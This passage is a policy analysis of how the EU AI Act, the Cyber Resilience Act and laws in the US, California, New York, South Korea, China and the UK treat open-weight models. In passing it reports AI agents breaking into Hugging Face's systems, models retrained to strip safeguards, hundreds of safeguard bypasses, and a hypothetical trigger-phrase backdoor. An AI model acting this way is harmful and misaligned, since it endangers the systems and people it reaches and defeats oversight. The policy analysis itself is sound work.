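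Most of the open models from these companies are too small for the safety chapter to apply. A possible exception is Grok 2. xAI published its weights in 2025 but not the amount of compute used to train it. Meta and Nvidia, the two developers whose published figures put an open model clearly over the threshold, are not on the list, and neither are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. The Code's rules on open release have therefore had few models to apply to. Kroet reports that Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code restricted innovation.

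Meta did sign a separate code on labelling AI-generated content, according to the European Commission, but that code has no bearing on systemic risk. Huxiu counts about 190 signatories, none of them a Chinese model developer.

Providers that have not signed the Code of Practice have the same legal duties as those that have. They must show the AI Office by other means how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's. The European Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information and access. Meta, which rejected the Code, may therefore have to explain its choices by reference to it. Meta could also use the Code's argument that security duties end when the weights become public.

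### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, request corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A provider can be fined just for refusing to answer a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

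The AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more demanding than the title suggests. Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about Article 55. In Mätzler's reading, the AI Office now expects companies to have classified their models, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Mätzler's firm sells representation to such companies, so it benefits if they take the requests seriously.

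The recipients' names do not appear to be public, and it is unclear whether any of them has an open model above the threshold. In the known follow-up, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November for more details about recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

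The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models. The channel for these companies could be especially useful for open-weight models, because a company that runs its own copy may notice a problem that the developer cannot see.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups, two MEPs and several researchers argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to be able to verify providers' claims about training compute and evaluation results. For open models, officials can already check evaluation results, but not training compute.

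### Developers with no office in the EU

The AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Under the European Commission's guidelines, uploading a model to a public repository where people in the EU can download it counts as placing it on the market. The provider is whoever uploads the model, not the repository. A laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco that publishes a systemic-risk model on Hugging Face must therefore meet every duty in Article 55.

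A developer outside the EU also needs an authorised representative in the EU to keep the documentation and deal with the AI Office, because open models with systemic risk are not exempt from this requirement. Under Article 54, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why if it has reason to believe the developer is breaking the rules. But a developer that ignores the Act might not appoint a representative at all.

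The Commission's power over a foreign developer depends on how much business or property the developer has in Europe. Meta earns a large part of its advertising revenue there, so a fine is a serious threat. Alibaba sells cloud services in the EU, and Huxiu reports that Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product-management software. A laboratory that only offers free downloads may have no European assets or customers, and courts outside the EU generally do not collect fines for foreign governments.

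When Italy's data protection authority questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the companies behind its chatbot replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download DeepSeek's model weights. This was a data protection case, but an order under the AI Act could have a similarly limited effect.

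A developer can also try to keep its model out of the EU. If the developer clearly excludes distribution and use there, including use inside other companies' products, the Commission does not treat it as the provider. The use policy for Meta's Llama 4 withholds rights to the multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU, but allows Europeans to use products that contain them. This exclusion is probably too narrow, because it must also cover products intended for the EU market.

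If a developer excluded the EU completely, a company that built the model into a product and sold it there would become the model's provider. It would have to meet the Article 55 duties for a model it did not train and whose data it may never have seen. It could test the model and put filters in its own product, but it could not undo the original release. Most companies would be sensible to choose another model. The Commission may therefore be able to limit commercial use of such a model in Europe without its developer's cooperation, but not private use by people who download it.

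## Is it coherent to exempt open source but not systemic-risk models?

Some of the duties in Article 55 of the AI Act become much less effective once a model's weights are public. That could be a reason to exempt open models from them, or to check open models more strictly before release. The choice depends on why the EU exempts open source.

### Three reasons for exempting open source

Supporters of the exemptions in the CRA and the AI Act argued that many open-source developers are not running a business, that publication already provides transparency, and that the cost of compliance would deter useful work.

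The CRA's exemption depends mostly on whether publishers monetise their software. Someone who gives away a closed program purely as a hobby is also outside the CRA. Monetisation therefore matters more than the licence, though an open licence brings clearer rules and makes the lighter role of steward available.

The AI Act's exemption for models depends much less on commercial activity. It starts from the licence, and providers can still sell optional services or a better model alongside the open one. OpenAI is one of the largest AI companies, but it could probably claim the exemption for gpt-oss-120b, which it published under the Apache 2.0 licence.

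Transparency is the main reason for the AI Act's exemption. It matters less in the CRA, where it lets makers of some open-source products assess their own compliance. Transparency justifies exempting software better than it justifies exempting models, because weights reveal far less than source code. Even in public source code, flaws can go unnoticed for years, as Log4j's did. *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (Kazeeva, 2026) cites a 2024 argument by the US cybersecurity agency CISA that models with public training data are more secure than models with only public weights and code, because users can check them for vulnerabilities. The AI Act requires open developers to provide only a summary of that data.

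Cost is a good reason to exempt volunteers from either law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 and raise development costs by up to 17 percent. Those are upper figures for the whole Act, and the documents that open developers can skip would cost less. The work at stake is also useful. Kazeeva reports a Harvard Business School estimate that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open source did not exist. A study for the European Commission estimated that 10 percent more open-source contributions would add 0.4 to 0.6 percent to GDP. Both estimates concern software, and legislators had no comparable figures for open models.

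The argument about cost weakens above the systemic-risk threshold, where training costs tens of millions of euros. Training compute is a fairly good measure of how much money a developer had, though it may be a poor measure of danger. For a model that cost €20 million to train, even €400,000 in compliance costs would add only 2 percent.

### Why the exemption stops at systemic risk

When the EU exempts an open-source developer, it usually makes someone else responsible. The maker of the baby monitor is responsible for the volunteer's video library, and the recruitment company is responsible for the hiring tool it builds on the volunteers' language model. In both cases, the software reaches the people it could harm through a business with customers and revenue.

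Criminals who download an open model and use it to attack a hospital will not assess its risks or report the incident, and there is no one between them and the developer to do so. If the EU exempted the developer, no one would have a duty to look for the danger before release. This is the best argument that the AI Act can coherently exempt open-source models but not those with systemic risk.

The duties also have different purposes. The documentation duties are meant to inform people, which publication can partly do, while Article 55 is meant to reduce harm. Publishing a model does not make it less able to help with an attack, and it lets users remove the safeguards.

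The AI Act gives developers of open models with systemic risk the same duties as developers of equally capable closed models. Open developers lose the advantage of the exemption, but the Act does not penalise them for openness.

One difficulty is that the EU does not treat other dangerous open-source tools this way. Security professionals have long published programs for breaking into computers so that defenders can test their own systems. The CRA covers flaws in such a program, not what people do with it, and a volunteer who publishes one without monetising it has no duties under it. According to Kazeeva's summary of CISA's view, security experts generally agree that publishing these tools helps defenders more than attackers, who would often get them anyway.

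The same could be true of AI models. But in 2023, Seger and colleagues expected the balance to shift towards attackers as models became more capable. So whether the EU is right to treat a powerful model differently from a hacking tool depends partly on evidence about how much harm open models add.

### How much risk does an open release add?

An open model's marginal risk is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. How much marginal risk open models add was a central question in the 2024 debate, and Kapoor and colleagues concluded that year that there was too little research to answer it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still described the added risk as unclear. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations do not systematically compare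 models with what is already available.

Researchers have better evidence on how far open models trail closed ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported results for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), and for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and had them attempt longer attacks on simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

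The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into indexes of general and cyber ability, and lists its findings on its *Open-weight models* page. A separate analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks, some private.

| Source | What it measured | How far the best open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
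| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public tests may overstate the ability of open models, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks in 2025, so open models have caught up somewhat on its tests. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability rose slightly, from three months in October 2025 to four in 2026. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026.

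On these figures, an open release rarely introduces an ability that no closed model already has, but it lets people use that ability without the closed developer's controls. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards.

The added risk depends on how well the closed developer's controls work. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the cyber test. Two models with similar abilities can therefore pose very different risks. However, the non-profit FAR.AI found hundreds of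 ways to bypass the safeguards of closed models from xAI and Google. Those companies can fix such weaknesses, but Zhipu cannot change copies that people run themselves.

Comparisons with existing models can also miss a large increase in risk that builds up over a series of releases, because each release raises the baseline for the next. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of practical biology knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot had similar scores, so gpt-oss-120b added little to what was already available for download. But the best models in the test were within five points of the estimated score of human experts.

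### Attackers have started using open models

For a long time there was little evidence of serious harm. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) noted in February that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warned against treating this as proof of safety. In September, Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, with no comparable rise in cyberattacks.

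But two months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that directs AI agents through an attack. Security testers had originally developed these frameworks for defence. The NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks largely to the availability of the frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, against the European Commission in October.

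The NCSC's finding supports part of the case for regulating open models. It shows that attackers use them, as the agency had forecast, and that these models make attacks faster and cheaper. But the agency did not report how many attacks involved an open model, and some attackers had bought illegal access to closed ones. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the NCSC saw. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can detect them fairly easily for now.

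A test by Epoch AI in October 2026 shows how an open model can speed up an old kind of attack. Firefox is an open-source browser, so its developers publish the code for a security fix before every user has received the update. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, a later Zhipu model, to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. Attackers have always been able to learn where a flaw was from its published fix, but attacks this cheap leave users less time to install it. Transparency is one of the main reasons for exempting open source, and it becomes riskier once capable models are easy to get.

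None of this justifies setting the systemic-risk threshold at exactly 10^25 FLOP. Using fewer parameters for each token makes a model cheaper to run and also reduces the compute needed to train it. The models that appeal most to cost-conscious attackers are therefore likely to fall below the threshold.

### Benefits for defence, research and competition

Defenders also use open models. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI considers this overstated, because hospitals cannot change their methods in a week, as ransomware gangs can. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term,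 because defenders cannot yet rely on autonomous systems.

Open models have clearer benefits for research and privacy. AISI, which regards the release of dangerous open models as an irreversible risk, uses open weights in some of its safety research. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone else.

Open models also put pressure on prices. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28. Low prices help start-ups compete, but they also attract attackers. Yew and colleagues add that a large company can protect its market position by giving away what a smaller rival sells, which some writers call "AI dumping".

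These benefits are good reasons to let developers publish capable models, but weaker reasons to exempt them from Article 55, because the AI Act lets developers release open models with systemic risk without official approval. The benefits would count against the Article 55 duties if those duties led developers to keep such models out of Europe. Kazeeva concludes that the Act discourages work on open-source projects based in Europe, but mainly from analysing the law, not from measuring what developers have done.

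### Can an open model document less than a closed one?

Six days after the political deal on the AI Act, Open Future objected that open models could be "less transparent and less well-documented" than proprietary ones. The tiered rules would have required basic documentation for all general-purpose models, but the exemption removed those duties for open models. Open Future thought this would tempt companies to choose an open licence to avoid the paperwork, against the spirit of open source. It considered the duties easy to meet and good practice for any well-run project.

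Open Future was commenting on the December 2023 compromise, but the final law has the same feature for models below the systemic-risk threshold.

The objection is only partly right. Closed developers give their documentation to officials and business customers, whereas open developers have to publish information for everyone. Officials may therefore know less about how an open model was made, but customers and independent researchers can usually learn more about what it does.

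Yew and colleagues describe ways to comply with the letter of the exemption while giving the public little. A company could publish a model that almost nobody can afford to run, or leave out the safety filters that businesses would need to use it in the EU. These were predictions, and they acknowledge that there was little evidence of such behaviour when they wrote. They also criticise the Act for not defining a free and open-source licence. The Commission's guidelines have since partly addressed this, but do not require a model to be affordable to run.

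Open Future proposed limiting the open-source exemption to AI systems and relying on the tiers for models. Open developers would then have had to record their training compute, making it easier for the AI Office to check whether a model had crossed the systemic-risk threshold. Open Future's critique did not mention this advantage. But volunteers would have had to write the same documents as large companies. Exempting only non-commercial developers would have spared volunteers this work while still requiring documents from a company like OpenAI, and it would have been closer to the CRA's approach.

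### Duties designed for hosted models

A different objection is that the EU wrote its rules for closed models. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists protections that stop working once people can run a model themselves. They include secure hardware and invisible marks in the output, which users can disable. A law that required these measures would favour closed developers without making open models safer.

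De Gregorio's criticism concerned the third draft of the Code of Practice, and the final Code's rules on security and monitoring address some of it. De Gregorio also suggested that marking requirements should apply to applications rather than models, and Article 50 of the AI Act does apply to systems.

The Code's post-release requirements still fit open models poorly, because an open developer can meet all of them and reduce the risk very little. But this does not show that open models should be exempt. The less a developer can do after release, the more its tests before release matter, and those tests apply to open and closed models alike.

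### Capable models below the threshold

The systemic-risk threshold is a sharp cutoff, but a model below it can be more dangerous than one above it. GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model in AISI's cyber tests. Published figures put its predecessor, GLM-5, below the threshold, and GLM-5.2 is below it too unless Zhipu used nearly 50% more compute to train it. According to The Next Web, Zhipu published no safety framework for GLM-5.2.

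One reply is that the compute threshold applies to open and closed models alike, so a closed model below it is also free of the duties in Article 55. The open licence removes only some paperwork. The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. On this view, the problem is that training compute is a poor measure of danger, and a better measure could replace it without changing the principle that open models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk.

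This reply is mostly persuasive, but it leaves out a difference between open and closed models. If a model is designated as posing systemic risk too late, its provider can still add safeguards for every user of a closed model, but not to copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. This is an argument for a lower threshold for open releases, or for testing for dangerous abilities before any large open release.

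De Gregorio favours controls on particular abilities, such as consistently writing programs that exploit serious flaws. These controls would match the danger more closely than a rule based on compute, but they would require reliable tests and someone to run them before release. Kazeeva cites the AI researcher Jenia Jitsev, who argues that a smarter model is not necessarily more harmful and that regulating by capability has no scientific basis. Evidence from cyber tests counts against this broad claim, at least for the ability to attack. Jitsev's argument is more convincing for general benchmarks, which mostly measure harmless skills.

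*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* suggests a middle course, in which the depth of testing depends on how an open model compares with the best closed ones. A release that surpassed them would get the most intensive checks and an outside audit. The AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities uses a similar comparison. The weakness of this comparison is that open models have consistently trailed closed ones, so a dangerous open model could still count as ordinary because a closed model was five months ahead.

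### Should AI models have stewards?

The AI Act has no equivalent of the CRA's steward, which has light duties and is exempt from fines. A research foundation that trains and publishes a model is its provider, just as a large company would be. If another organisation later looks after the model, answers users' questions and collects problem reports, it has no duties unless it retrains the model very extensively.

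Legislators had less need for stewards in the AI Act than in the Cyber Resilience Act. Thousands of people may contribute to an open-source program that no company owns, and without a steward nobody would be responsible for it. A model above the systemic-risk threshold normally has one developer who paid for the training and can be held responsible for the model. An exemption from fines, like the one stewards have, would also be hard to defend for an organisation that published a model able to cause large-scale harm.

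The lack of a steward matters more when a developer closes down or loses interest, because copies of its model stay in use and nobody has to track them. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that people have retrained numerous open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. A steward could collect reports about such versions and warn the companies that use the original. It could not repair a model as easily as a foundation repairs a program, since even a small correction may need more training and new tests, and people who misuse the model would not install the correction. A steward would therefore be more useful for the many models below the threshold, as a supplement to the provider's duties.

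### Are model weights software?

The two laws could also apply to the same release, but it is unsettled whether the CRA covers weights published on their own. Under Article 3(4) of the CRA, software means whatever part of an electronic information system is made up of "computer code". A weights file is a long list of numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations, so in that respect it is more like a photograph or a database than a program.

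But there is a reasonable argument that the CRA should cover a model's weights, since they largely determine what the model does and can contain security flaws. A developer might, for instance, train a model to reveal confidential data whenever somebody types a certain phrase. If the CRA is meant to make digital products secure, it would be odd to examine the program that runs the model and ignore the weights. Some file formats for weights can also contain instructions that a computer carries out when it opens the file.

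The Commission has not settled the question. The January 2026 version of the European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains how the CRA relates to laws on machinery, aviation, health data and several other subjects, but has no entry on the AI Act. According to Orrick, the final guidance of July 2026 notes that the two laws may overlap, and the Commission has indicated it may address the overlap in future guidance.

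The position is clearer for complete AI products. A downloadable chat program is software, whatever the status of its weights. Under Article 12 of the CRA, a product that is a high-risk AI system under the AI Act generally meets that Act's cybersecurity requirement if it meets the CRA's security requirements.

If weights did count as software, the CRA's rules for open source might not cover them. Those rules apply only if the source code is openly shared, and nobody has decided what a model's source code would be. It might be the weights, the training code or even the data. On a strict reading, a company that published only weights could not use those rules and might have to comply as the manufacturer of a free commercial product.

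The CRA would also burden open-weight models more than closed ones. Orrick notes that software that users access remotely without installing it regularly falls outside the CRA. A closed model that people use through a website would then fall outside it, although one that powers a mobile app could be covered as part of the app. The same model published for download could be covered as a product in its own right.

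### One release under both laws

Imagine a language model published under the Apache 2.0 licence, with its weights, architecture and usage information, together with a small chat program that runs it. The program makes the CRA relevant even if weights are not software. Three different publishers might release this package:

- a hobbyist in the EU who earns nothing from it;
- a foundation in the EU that maintains it for companies to build on and spends all its earnings on non-profit aims;
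- a large company in the EU that gives it away, with a button in the chat program for buying extra computing capacity.

| Publisher | CRA, whatever the model's size | AI Act, below the threshold | AI Act, above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | No duties | Copyright policy and training summary, if the release counts as commercial activity | Full documentation and systemic-risk duties, on the same condition |
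| Foundation | Steward | Copyright policy and training summary | Full documentation and systemic-risk duties |
| Company | Manufacturer of the chat program | Copyright policy and training summary | Full documentation and systemic-risk duties |

The CRA column differs from one publisher to the next and stays the same however powerful the model is. The AI Act columns are almost the reverse. Its duties for models depend on what was published, and a foundation has the same list as a company with thousands of employees. (Whoever places the chat program on the market also has the transparency duties for AI systems.)

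Even "monetisation" means different things under the two laws. The company's button for extra capacity works much like the paid servers of the free VPN in the Commission's draft CRA guidance, so the company would be a manufacturer under the CRA. Under the AI Act guidelines, the same button is an optional paid service and does not count as monetisation, so the company would keep its open-source exemption under that Act.

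The foundation cannot be fined as a steward under the CRA, but as the provider of a model with systemic risk it could be fined up to €15 million under the AI Act, even if its annual income is far smaller. This difference makes sense if the model is dangerous, but less so if the model is well behind the best ones and passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold because its training was inefficient. In that case, the foundation could contest the classification.

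The argument for coherence is weaker in the hobbyist's case. The AI Act's duties depend on commercial activity, yet the Act has no equivalent of the CRA's rule for unmonetised software. The Commission's non-binding guidelines treat uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A court might instead hold that someone who publishes a model without any business purpose has not placed it on the market. Article 55 would then not apply to that person, however dangerous the model was.

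Few hobbyists can spend tens of millions of euros on training, so the gap has little practical effect today. It would matter more if training became much cheaper, or if a wealthy donor or a large group of volunteers paid for a powerful model and gave it away. To be consistent with their purpose, the systemic-risk rules would have to require an assessment of such a model even if its publisher was not acting commercially.

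## What have other governments done about open models, and what could they copy?

The EU relaxes its rules for open models only below the systemic-risk threshold. In August 2026, the United States reportedly exempted open models from its testing scheme, with no upper limit. California, New York and South Korea do not exempt open models, but their rules start at ten times the EU's compute threshold. China mainly regulates services offered to the public, and the UK relies on voluntary testing.

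### The American exemption has no ceiling

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether open or closed. It also commissioned a study of open weights from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which concluded in July 2024 that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

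Days before leaving office, the Biden administration also issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The controls did not apply to published weights, or to closed models less powerful than the best open model. The EU's Code of Practice later used similar reasoning when it lifted security duties for models weaker than one anybody can download. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the export controls.

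The present policy began with the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified benchmark of how well models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing. The order does not mention open weights or training compute.

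The exemption is in a framework that officials showed to AI companies on 4 August but did not publish. People briefed on it told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and that it does not clearly define the last two terms. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, Wall Street Journal, 2026) described an exemption for open models made by US companies. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) did not mention that limit. The difference may not matter, because Ramkumar also reported that the scheme covers only closed American models.

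The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Tech Brew noted in August that the White House had not explained the exemption either. TechCentral.ie reported that the exemption was probably meant to help the United States compete with China.

If an American company develops a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, officials expect to test it before release only if the company plans to keep the weights private. They could then help operators of critical infrastructure prepare. According to Fortune (2026), companies that work with open weights were unsure whether they could submit their models at all. Yet early testing is more useful for an open model, because its developer cannot later correct copies that others have downloaded.

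The exemption affects only open models that reach the capability threshold, which are the ones that most need testing. One defence of the exemption is that open models are not yet good enough to need testing. Dahlkamp and colleagues wrote that open models did not offer the same advanced capabilities as the top American models. If that is so, the threshold already excludes them, and they don't need the exemption.

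Fortune also objected that the exemption leaves out the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. Including them would probably have changed little. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that the scheme depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and that China does not care about that. Officials were separately negotiating limits on the use of Chinese models.

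The exemption may not last. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026), in the Daily Signal, reported that officials had told companies they were considering adding open models to the review. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press coverage, also reported that open models might face review if their capabilities jumped. That would give the American exemption an upper limit like the EU's, though developers would not know where it was.

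Congress was considering binding rules. In June, two House members published a draft that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group quoted in Roll Call thought the draft did too little (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Senate negotiators went further and discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the decision in court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). They had not published a text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether the power would cover open weights.

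A separate bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The bill treats open models mainly as a matter of competition between countries, while the EU's criteria do not distinguish by nationality.

### California rewrote its bill for open developers

The law firm Pillsbury (2026) names California and New York as states that have passed laws on frontier models. California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 of 2024, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms and to be able to shut a model down.

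Open-source developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on a stranger's computer. They also feared liability for what other people did to their models. The legislators amended the bill in response:

- The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer controlled.
- A company that fine-tuned a covered model became responsible for its own version if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.
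- "Reasonable care" replaced a stricter standard, under which developers had to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety.

The original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over smaller modifications, including cheap ones that removed safeguards. For a model just above the threshold, the fine-tuning limit was close to the one-third rule that the European Commission adopted a year later.

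Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

A year later, Newsom signed a lighter law, Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026. It again applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, but it mostly requires disclosure. Every developer of such a model must publish a short transparency report on release and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. A "large" developer, with annual revenue above $500 million including its affiliates, must also publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

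Senate Bill 53 has no open-source exemption. It defines deployment to include making a model available for "modification" or "copying", which covers publishing weights. But it leaves out some duties that an open developer could not meet. The safety framework has to explain how the developer secures "unreleased" weights, so the duty to secure them ends on publication, as it does under the EU's Code. The bill also doesn't require developers to shut down copies.

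The law's definition of an incident fits open models less well. It includes unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but an open licence authorises everyone to modify the weights, so that part would rarely apply. A developer that learned of harm from a catastrophic risk would still have to report it.

The compute threshold probably matters more to open developers than any of this wording. Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold but well below California's. A model with DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 49 billion active parameters would need 340 trillion training tokens to reach California's threshold of 10^26 operations, about ten times what DeepSeek reported. That threshold would not cover any open model released up to April 2026 whose training compute can be estimated from published figures.

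The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. The EU has no equivalent rule. New York's wording might just have covered a distilled model that took 4.4 × 10^24 operations, because the computing would cost roughly $6 million on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $2 an hour.

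Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It is due to take effect in January 2027. Drafts in both houses of Congress would override some state AI laws, the House draft for three years, so neither state can be sure of keeping its rules.

### South Korea, China and the UK

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026. Article 32 covers AI systems whose training compute exceeds a level set by decree. The decree sets that level at 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is. Businesses must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry.

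The Korean act has no exemption for open models, though it applies only to those who do business in AI. It also covers foreign companies whose conduct affects Korean users, and the larger ones must appoint a local representative. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, which is unlikely to change a large foreign developer's plans.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate content for the public in China. Article 2 exempts companies and research bodies that develop the technology but do not offer it to the public there. A laboratory that only publishes weights therefore seems to have few duties under the measures. A company that runs a public chatbot on those weights must comply in full. It is responsible for the content and, if the service could influence public opinion, must pass a security assessment and register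 its algorithm. The measures place most duties on the integrator, as the EU does for most open-source software. But their main purpose is to control what people read, and they set no threshold above which a developer takes on duties just by publishing weights.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests closed models by agreement with their developers. It can test open models without an agreement by downloading the weights, as it did with GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test them before release.

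| Jurisdiction | What triggers the main duties | Effect of open release | Where an exemption ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | General-purpose model; heavier duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Removes some documentation duties | At systemic risk |
| United States, framework of August 2026 | Classified test of cyber capabilities; participation is voluntary | Removes the model from the scheme | No ceiling reported |
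| California, Senate Bill 53 | More than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | No exemption, but no duty to secure published weights | Not applicable |
| New York, RAISE Act | Similar to California | No general exemption | Not applicable |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, plus conditions on capability and risk | No exemption | Not applicable |
| China, Interim Measures | Offering a generative AI service to the public | Duties fall on whoever runs the service | No ceiling |
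| UK | Voluntary agreement | Officials can test without permission after release | Not applicable |

### The letter of July 2026

Eleven days before the White House showed companies its framework, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Constantin's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign at first. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and Amazon among them, but not Anthropic.

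The signatories argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task, and let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. On security, they argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outsiders can find flaws in an open model that they cannot see in a closed one. They also asked policymakers not to treat all distillation as theft.

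The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that governments should not prohibit open weights or impose "premature restrictions", and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

That last request is the hardest to reconcile with the concession. If nobody can reverse a release, a government that waits for demonstrated harm can do little about the model that caused it and can only restrict later ones. The comparison with open-source software has the same weakness, because criminals have no reason to install a safer version of a model.

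OpenAI and Anthropic had warned Washington about the risks of strong Chinese open models, according to Lichtenberg (2026). OpenAI later signed the letter, but this does not necessarily contradict its warning, because the letter is about American leadership. Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them. Companies that sell access to closed models would gain if governments restricted free competitors.

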